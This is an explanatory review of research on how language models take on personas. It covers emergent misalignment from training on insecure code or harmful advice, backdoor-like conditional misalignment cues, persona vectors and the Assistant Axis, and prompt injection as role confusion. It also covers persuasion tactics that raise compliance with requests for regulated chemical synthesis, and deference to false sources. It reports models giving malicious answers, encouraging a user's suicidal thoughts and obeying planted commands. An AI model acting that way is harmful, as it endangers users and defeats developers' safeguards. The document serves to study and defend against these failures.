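In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that a model trained on text by many authors learns to infer what the author of a passage probably believes and wants, and uses this to predict the rest. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators*, which distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. On this view, the model is like the laws of physics and the characters are like things that happen under those laws, so a character can have goals even if the model has none. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that role play and simulation are useful ways to understand what chat assistants do.

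Marks and colleagues credit these writers and others, and claim no originality for the idea. Their persona selection model, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026, turns it into four claims:

- Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes hypotheses about the assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
- Post-training updates the distribution. When developers train a model to give reply y to input x, hypotheses that predict y gain weight and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it.
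- The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation still affect which version of the assistant appears.
- The assistant persona's behaviour is a key determinant of the whole system's behaviour. To predict what the system will do, ask what that character would do.

The second claim is Bayes' rule again, with training examples in place of the prompt:

p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, persona) × p(persona).

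Marks and colleagues also note limits to their claims. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a tool. The assistant may not be one coherent persona in every context, and the model can drop the character altogether. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 received a message containing only a placeholder from a programming template, it continued with many lines of code, as if the message were part of a script.

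Some everyday behaviour fits the account. In an answer about why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. A developer seems to have little reason to train a model to say this, but a human shopkeeper might well write it. Such examples are weak evidence, though, because a model that repeated common phrases would produce some of them too. Experiments that change a model's training and measure what else changes are a better test.

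### Emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Betley and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not warn them about it. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

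The persona selection model explains the result as an inference about what sort of character would write such code. Suppose an ordinary helpful assistant would slip an unrequested security hole into 1% of its coding replies, and a saboteur into 50%. Each training example then favours the saboteur 50 to 1. If the saboteur starts with odds of 1 to 999, two examples raise its probability to about 71%. A saboteur also behaves badly outside programming. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would write it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the examples barely change the odds.

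Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure replies but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the rewritten requests still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original ones.

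This explanation is easy to give after the fact. If the models had stayed harmless, someone could have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. The training examples do not look careless, however, because every reply completes an unfinished program with a few lines that contain a security flaw. A later experiment is a better test, because a different result would have been harder to explain. Training a model to use archaic bird names made it answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. People who use such names mostly wrote in that century, so the explanation clearly predicts a shift in this direction.

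The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from more than one developer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each reply, with no bad examples to copy. They think this suggests that training draws on a representation the model already has.

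If training worked exactly like Bayes' rule, thousands of examples would make one hypothesis about the assistant nearly certain. These models still gave acceptable answers most of the time, so the rule describes the direction of the change better than its size.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

The reversal was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models that had passed the standard questions and retested them with prompts that resembled the harmful part of the models' training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

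| Model and training | Cue in the test prompt | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Answer formatted as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Answer formatted as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
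| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had asked for | A teaching purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer formatted as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |

GPT-4o trained on requested insecure code gave only 0.3% misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching, so the result in the fourth row depends on the model. The fish recipes are the clearest case. All of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones concerned fish, and the model learned a character that was dangerous only when the context involved the sea. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" as well as unconditional ones. This fits the third claim of the persona selection model, that context still selects among versions of the assistant. A model can therefore pass a standard safety test and fail the same test in another format.

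Some of the cues are harder to explain in terms of character. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a test question used the same answer format as the 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then tried a technique called inoculation prompting, repeating the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, so that the instruction would account for the odd answers. Seven of ten models trained this way claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of replies when the instruction was absent at test time, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although these varied widely between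 models.

A reader who inferred character from meaning would not respond that way to the opposite instruction, so the models seem to have responded partly to the wording the two instructions share. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. A prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produces. This similarity predicts the effect better than comparing the texts alone. The resemblance that matters is therefore between the model's internal states, and it can differ from what a person would notice in the texts.

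### Persona features and persona vectors

If training selects a persona that the model already has, traces of that persona should appear in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, so its features reflect what GPT-4o had learned to represent there. Then they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten stood out for their effect on misalignment.

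The most powerful of the ten features is called the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The feature is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, so an adversarial prompt and a fine-tuning run can act on the same internal feature. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

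The feature's activity also rose before the standard tests detected any misalignment, when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. At the same proportion, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers when they asked for the output as a Python string. Standard tests may also miss misalignment that remains after retraining. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's measured misalignment to 0.1% with 35 small training steps on secure code, but they used ordinary test questions. The last row of the table suggests that some of the learned behaviour can survive much longer retraining, at a low rate and given the right cue.

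Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models. They chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of what activates them, and about a fifth of these produced misalignment when amplified. Amplifying one feature of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never produced misalignment, so the effect is not a general result of disturbing the model.

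They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features. The companies have not published their models' pretraining data, so an open collection of documents stood in for it. The search turned up recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful power. The features may well come from such stories, but training the models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned. The models did become misaligned when trained on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content. Apparently, either the assistant has to produce the bad replies itself or the machine-written phrasing of the pairs plays some part, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

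A simpler method needs no second network. Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy". They collect activations while the model shows the trait and while it does not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use a trait's vector both to monitor the trait and to control it, since subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Marks and colleagues support their account by citing Chen and colleagues' finding that system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all move a model along the same vectors. Training and prompting therefore seem to change a persona in partly the same way, as Bigelow and colleagues' experiments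 with steering and sample answers also suggested.

### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors describe single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role to get its vector, then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most.

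The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other. The models' default assistant was about 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the fully played roles, and this vector closely matches the main direction.

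Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. Given the same texts, the base version of Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same main directions as the chat version. Adding the axis from two chat models to their corresponding base models also changed how the base models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The assistant therefore appears to inherit a good deal from helpful professionals in human writing, and post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

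A model's position on the axis affects how it responds to persona jailbreaks, which ask for harmful help from a character likely to give it. These jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end lowered the success rates significantly. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

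Conversations can also move a model along the axis without any attack. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each conversation lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

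Most of the drift came from the user's latest message rather than from slow accumulation over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. In a conversation that opened with a persona jailbreak, ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples, after complying consistently before.

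A model farther from the assistant end of the axis tends to answer harmful questions more often, but distance does not determine what it will do. After a model played a role in one turn, its position on the axis correlated with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

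Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the movement. Their method, activation capping, replaces the activation h at several layers with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If the activation's component along the axis, h·v, is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to exactly τ. With well-chosen settings, this cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on four tests of ability. The remaining 40% may come from features of character that one straight line does not capture. The users were simulated and none of the models was a frontier system or used step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the drift in current products is unknown.

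### Objections to the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona hides a simpler pattern. They trained six models on narrow harmful data, in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 user prompts. They measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the model's activations before training. Closer prompts got more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

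They then compared training with prompting. If narrow training simply switched a model to an evil persona, a model instructed to be evil should behave the same way. Across four models, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.75 after training, −0.08 with an instruction to be evil, and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers. However, the correlations varied widely between models. With the instruction, they ranged from −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, slightly stronger than after training, to +0.69 in Gemma 3. The figures are also based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the pattern look tighter than it would for single prompts.

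Their other results are harder to explain by a single evil persona. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced emergent misalignment by about half on average. In Olmo 3.1, the internal direction associated with misalignment from bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question greatly changed how malicious the answers were, even though such tokens reveal nothing about anyone's character.

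These findings count against the idea that training replaces the assistant with a single, general villainous persona. The persona selection model can accommodate most of the findings because it allows for many context-dependent personas, but this flexibility makes its predictions less specific. Unlike the persona account so far, Li and colleagues' distance measure gives a numerical prediction before training begins. However, it failed to predict the effect of the random tokens or of paraphrases. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the trained models' answers did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

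Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant only as a means to them. People often picture this as a monster, called a shoggoth, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to show. For example, a developer might train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though none of its characters is deceiving anyone.

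The evidence does not settle whether post-trained models contain a hidden agent with stable goals. Outside the chat format, these models mostly continue text as base models do, which counts against such an agent. But in one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that promised it a task it tends to prefer if a coin came up heads, and one it tends to avoid if the coin came up tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, while its base model gave each about 50% over many versions of the test. So the assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user.

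Post-training also creates some new internal features, though in one study fewer than 1% of features were new. These often relate to behaviours such as refusal, so refusal may depend less on characters from human text than a trait like sarcasm does. Unreadable strings found by optimisation are also hard to explain in terms of characters, because no plausible character would become more helpful after reading one. Marks and colleagues treat the effect of these strings as a fault in the model's simulation of the assistant. They may be right, but their account becomes harder to test as more failures are attributed to bad simulation. They also expect that much more post-training could make models less persona-like, although they had not noticed this during 2025.

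### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

The persona account concerns the character who writes the reply. In a chat, the model must also keep track of who wrote the rest of the text. The transcripts that made base models act like assistants labelled each speaker with ordinary words such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Developers later replaced these labels with role tags, special markers that the software inserts around each passage. The five common roles are now system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant, reasoning (the model's working before it answers) and tool (outside material such as a web page).

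Roles also determine how much authority an instruction has. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and models treat text from tools as information rather than as instructions to follow. A model trained this way should ignore an instruction planted in a CV or web page, because it arrives as tool output.

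To follow the hierarchy, a model has to identify each passage's role and then give it the right rank. Earlier studies showed that models often behave the same way when researchers move an instruction from one role to another. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which step failed, since a model might recognise a passage as tool output and follow the instructions in it anyway.

### Measuring the role a model assigns

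*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces a way to measure the first step using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary labelled conversations could succeed by detecting style alone, because the tags and the style always match. User passages have user tags and contain questions, and reasoning passages have reasoning tags and read like someone working through a problem.

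They avoided this by taking passages of ordinary web text and placing each one inside all five kinds of role tag in turn. The words are identical across the five versions, so the only thing that can help the probe is the effect of the tags on the activations. For every token t with activation hₜ, the trained probe gives a probability for each role. The reasoning score, for instance, is

P(reasoning | hₜ).

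They then used the probe in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. The probe had never been trained on a conversation, so what it learned evidently carries over to real ones.

When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, their probe still gave the reasoning passages a reasoning score of 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the same passages had a reasoning score of 85% and a user score of only 2%. The probe was trained only to detect tags, but it also responded to style, and it followed style when the two conflicted. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

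The pattern extended beyond gardening and reasoning. In four open models, text that real users wrote in 200 conversations still had a user score of 76% to 88% when it was labelled as tool output, and its tool score never exceeded 20%.

A model could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning if it gives style too much weight. Suppose it treats a user tag as favouring "user" over "reasoning" by 5 to 1, and reasoning style as favouring "reasoning" by 50 to 1. Together they favour reasoning by 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A tag that only the developer's software can insert should outweigh any amount of style. But if tags and style always agree in training, a model that relies mostly on style makes few mistakes, so training does little to correct the weights. Style is also a good guide to who wrote a passage in most human writing.

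Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but their experiments suggest a weaker conclusion. Their probe learned to tell the tags apart on identical web text, so the tags do affect the activations. In the conversation experiments, style affected the same measurement more strongly than the tags did. A model might also keep information about tags in a form that this kind of probe does not detect.

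### What role confusion means for the hierarchy

The scores predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages, varied the text around it, and asked an agent only to summarise the pages. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed the command 2% of the time when its user score was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest. The score still predicted obedience after they controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text. An attack designed around role confusion succeeded 60% of the time on average against six models that had blocked nearly all standard jailbreaks.

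This limits what training on the hierarchy can achieve. If a model represents a line from a web page as the user's, training it to give the user's instructions more weight will make it follow that line more reliably. Developers can instead train models to recognise known attacks, and Ye and colleagues think most current defences work this way. They point to models that have near-perfect scores on published tests but fail almost every time against people who keep adapting their attacks. A model trained to treat commands to upload files as likely attacks will also refuse some users who want a file uploaded.

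Role confusion may also explain why instructions in a long system prompt become less effective. The system score fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the input, and inserting system tags later in the text made no difference. The models seem to have learned that system text comes first, as it does in nearly every conversation, and to rely more on position than on the tag. If a developer adds a rule to the end of a long list, the model may barely represent it as the developer's text.

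The probe results come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest current systems or for models trained specifically to separate roles. Until someone tests those systems, role confusion is a reason to follow David C's advice to limit what a model can do after it reads outside text.

The role of a passage and the character of the assistant may also affect each other. Ye and colleagues suggest, as a question for future work, that an enthusiastic product page could make an assistant more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend the product, even if the page contains no instructions.

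## Do the social cues that sway people also sway models?

People are more likely to agree to a request when it comes from an expert, a relative or someone who has just done them a favour. Human writing contains many such exchanges, so a model that predicts it well should learn that these cues change the likely reply. Context cues, such as a claimed profession, a compliment or a remark about what other people do, change the chance that the model grants a request without changing the request itself. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these effects but provide less evidence about their causes.

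### Seven principles of persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, 2026). They tested seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in people. For each principle, they wrote a treatment prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated drugs or chemicals. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

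Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the treatment prompts. The table lists the rates for each principle. Its last column gives the odds ratio (the odds of compliance with the treatment divided by the odds with the control), calculated from the rounded rates.

| Principle | What the treatment changed | Control | Treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
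| Commitment | The model first answers an easier related question | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user put more effort into the notes they supply | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | The message implies that time is short | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Social proof | The user mentions what students commonly do | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
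| Unity | A sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |

The pooled rates give an odds ratio of (0.513/0.487) / (0.353/0.647), or about 1.9. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that persuasion more than doubled the odds. The two figures don't really conflict, because averaging the seven ratios on a log scale gives 2.1, and pooling groups with different base rates usually makes an odds ratio smaller.

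Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, but their size varied a great deal. In the magazine's main example, replacing a stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, an increase almost three times the average for the unity principle.

Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models respond as if they had human motives, such as a wish to fit in or defer to experts, without having human experience. The experiment tested only models, so it does not show whether the same cues would sway people to a similar degree.

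### Reading the 16-point lift

Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot on every candidate request. They then picked one request from each of six categories, choosing those that models sometimes granted and sometimes refused. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, because no cue can raise a rate that is already 100%, and changes are hard to see when the rate is near zero. But it also means 35.3% is not the rate at which these models help with dangerous chemistry in general.

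The same odds ratio also produces very different increases at other base rates. An odds ratio of 1.9 raises 50% to about 66%, but it raises 1% to only 1.9%. This could still matter to someone who keeps trying, since the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would rise from 63% to 85%. It is still unclear whether the ratio stays near 1.9 for requests that models almost always refuse.

Commitment accounts for a third of the total increase in compliance, and its control and treatment prompts are less closely matched than the other pairs. In the published example, the control is only the question, while the treatment adds an earlier exchange. The model can then continue from its own helpful answer on a related subject, which could raise compliance without anything like a human wish to be consistent. Without commitment, the rounded figures give an average increase of about 12 points, from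 34% to 46%, and an odds ratio of 1.7.

The bare question, which got 47% compliance, also serves as a baseline for every principle, because all were tested on the same models and chemicals. The treatments for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all got less compliance, and the six treatments other than commitment averaged 46%. So on average, a user would have gained nothing by replacing the bare question with one of these six prompts.

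This happened because the wording of the control prompts also affects compliance, which ranges from 19% to 57% across the controls. In the authority and unity controls, for example, a stranger approaches a student and asks the question. That scene seems to make the models more cautious, and replacing the stranger with a sister brings compliance back to about the level of the question asked on its own. The experiment is good evidence that a social cue matters when the rest of the scene stays the same, but weaker evidence for the claim by Meincke and colleagues that a malicious user needs only familiar persuasion tactics.

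Each rate in the table comes from 9,000 conversations, so random error is only about half a percentage point. But each principle was tested with only one pair of wordings, and another pair might work better or worse. All seven pairs raised compliance, which would have a probability of only 1 in 128 if each pair were equally likely to raise or lower it. However, the seven pairs are not a random sample of possible wordings. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), two of the researchers explain that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a tactic, and that they had to make the time pressure less obvious. Meincke and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a ranking of the principles.

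### Partial compliance and the judge

A language model rated the replies on a three-level scale. A reply that named ingredients but withheld quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and one that gave such details counted as full compliance. Dolan describes the 35.3% as models complying "in some capacity", which suggests that the headline rates include partial compliance. If so, fewer than 51.3% of replies in the treatment group gave full instructions. The scale also measures how specific a reply is, not whether it is correct, so a reply with a wrong procedure could still count as full compliance.

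Two people checked 70 of the conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with the judge's. That is reasonable agreement, but 70 conversations are too few to show whether the judge makes the same errors on control and treatment replies. If it does, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives

measured lift = (TPR − FPR) × true lift,

so errors would make the effect look smaller than it is. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a measured lift of 16 points would mean a true one of 20. If the errors differ, they can create a lift. Suppose the true rate is 40% in both groups and the TPR is 0.9, but the FPR is 0.05 for control replies and 0.15 for treatment replies. The measured rates would be 39% and 45%. Keeping the scene the same within a pair makes such a difference less likely, although this helps less with commitment.

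### The 2025 pilot

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested one older model, GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. The seven persuasion principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, an odds ratio of about 5.

The fall from about 5 to 1.9 fits the researchers' view that newer models are harder to persuade. But the requests and wordings changed along with the models, so the fall doesn't measure how much harder. In the pilot, the bare request for an insult succeeded 19% of the time, and all seven treatments did better, including authority at 72% and scarcity at 85%. In the later study, most treatments did no better than the bare question.

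### Framing harmless instructions

A persuasive cue may get a model to comply with a forbidden request by making the request seem safer, and that effect is hard to separate from the effects of deference or flattery. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) avoided refusals by giving models two harmless but conflicting instructions, such as arguing that remote work improves productivity and arguing that it reduces productivity. They put a short phrase before the second instruction and counted how often the model followed only that instruction.

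One study uses the term "pragmatic framing" for text that affects how a listener should interpret an instruction without changing the task. It tested 400 such phrases, averaging eight words each, on 50 pairs of instructions with five open models, all post-trained. The phrases used 13 strategies, including claims of rank, reminders of past favours and hypothetical scenarios.

Without any phrase, the models usually attempted both tasks and followed only the second instruction 3.8% of the time on average. A meaningful phrase raised that figure to 46.9%, while nonsense text of similar length in the same place raised it to 26.3%. About half of the rise therefore came from adding any text at all, and the meaning of the phrase added about 21 points. Meaningful phrases raised the figure more than nonsense did in all five models.

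The strategies also ranked in much the same order in every model. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.84, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.80 between pairs of models. Averaged over the five models, reciprocity came first at 63% and claims of rank second at 62%. Commitment was tenth at 39%. Social proof was second to last at 26%, no better than nonsense text.

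In the PNAS experiment, commitment and social proof were among the strongest principles and reciprocity was among the weakest. The two studies used the same names for quite different things. Commitment in the PNAS experiment was an answer the model had actually given earlier, but for Geng and colleagues it was a sentence claiming that the model had helped before. Both PNAS reciprocity prompts supplied notes and differed only in how much work the user had put in, so both contained the favour.

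Different cues also suit different tasks. A phrase that reminds the model of the user's patience and asks for help now is a good reason to prioritize one instruction over another. Saying that other assistants can do what one instruction asks is not a good reason, because they can probably do what the other asks too. But when the model might refuse a request, the same remark suggests that the request is acceptable.

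*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five persuasion tactics on models in simulated emergency-care consultations. Success rates ranged only from 35.1% to 39.3%, and the differences were not significant. Different models seem to respond very similarly to the same phrases on the same task, but no ranking of social cues has held up across tasks.

Geng and colleagues think these phrases influence models because they carry weight in human writing, but their experiment does not test this. They also point out that responding to such phrases is not always a fault, since a good assistant would not ignore "this is urgent". The smallest model, Mistral-7B, responded least, which they attribute to a limited grasp of social cues rather than better resistance.

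### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or prefers, even when the user is wrong. Developers have trained against it for several years, and some models now resist it well. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept insisting on a false statement. The most resistant model agreed with the statement in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

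Models defer much more to a cited source. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of them, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the trivia answers they otherwise got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not misled. Most models were less affected when a user who claimed to be an expert gave the same wrong answer.

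Following a source can be the right response. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, and a source that is right 95% of the time endorses the alternative. The odds of the alternative become (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.05) = 4.75, a probability of 83%, so the model should change its answer. But the model should not assume a source is this reliable just because a line of text describes it as verified, since anyone who can edit a web page can add that line.

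Kumar and Chopra also tested whether models handle sources and users in the same way internally. They computed a "source direction" much like a persona vector, by comparing prompts where a source endorses a wrong answer with neutral prompts, and found a "user direction" in the same way. Removing a direction v from an activation h means replacing h with

h − (h·v)v,

where v has length one. The table gives the change in how often three open models followed the wrong answer, in percentage points.

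| Model | Direction removed | When a source is wrong | When a user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction had little effect on deference to sources, so a model trained not to give in to users may still defer to a misleading web page. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the models use one large shared component to represent that there is an endorsement, and a small remaining component to represent who made it.

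A second experiment supports the idea that the endorser's identity matters. Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged and shifted the models' activations from "source" towards "user". This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues' influence, measured by the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong answers. In most models, removing the Assistant Axis barely changed deference to sources, so it is probably not just part of the helpful assistant's character.

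Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that in simulated conversations between AI agents, those with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests.

### Distance, ownership and allies

People accept views close to their own more readily than distant ones, defend positions they have already taken, and resist a majority much better when they have at least one ally. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) looked for these three patterns in up to eight models, using 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. A model with only a general tendency to agree would instead give way more and more as pressure increased.

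Most models moved readily towards a view one or two points from their own, but much less towards a distant one. The effect did not appear in a small set of factual questions.

They also presented models with a position the model had not preferred and told it that this was its own previous answer, the user's answer or another AI's. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. For the newer GPT-5.4, the gap between its own supposed answer and another AI's was only 5 points. Most of the effect came from the word "your", since removing it from the cue lowered adoption significantly while removing the words "Note that" did not.

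For the third pattern, a model gave its answer and then read arguments from three other copies of itself. The two less capable models lost confidence steadily with each additional copy that disagreed. The five more capable models held their position when two copies disagreed and one agreed, and three of those five gave way, on average, only when all three copies disagreed.

This step at unanimity resembles the human result, and a simple tendency to agree would not predict it. But in three of the more capable models, confidence rose more with one ally and two opponents than with three supporters. That makes little sense as a response to evidence, and it goes beyond the human finding that an ally helps people resist. Wang and Koch conclude that the models' patterns of resistance are inherited from people rather than rational. Their results show a resemblance to people, but they did not vary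 the models' training data, so the inheritance is an inference.

### What reasoning changes

The three models in the PNAS experiment reasoned before answering and still responded to persuasion. Their reasoning sometimes included a description of the tactic, such as that the user was trying to flatter the model. Meincke and colleagues take this as a sign that the susceptibility lies below explicit reasoning. But they did not run the same models with reasoning switched off, so their experiment can't show whether reasoning reduced the effect.

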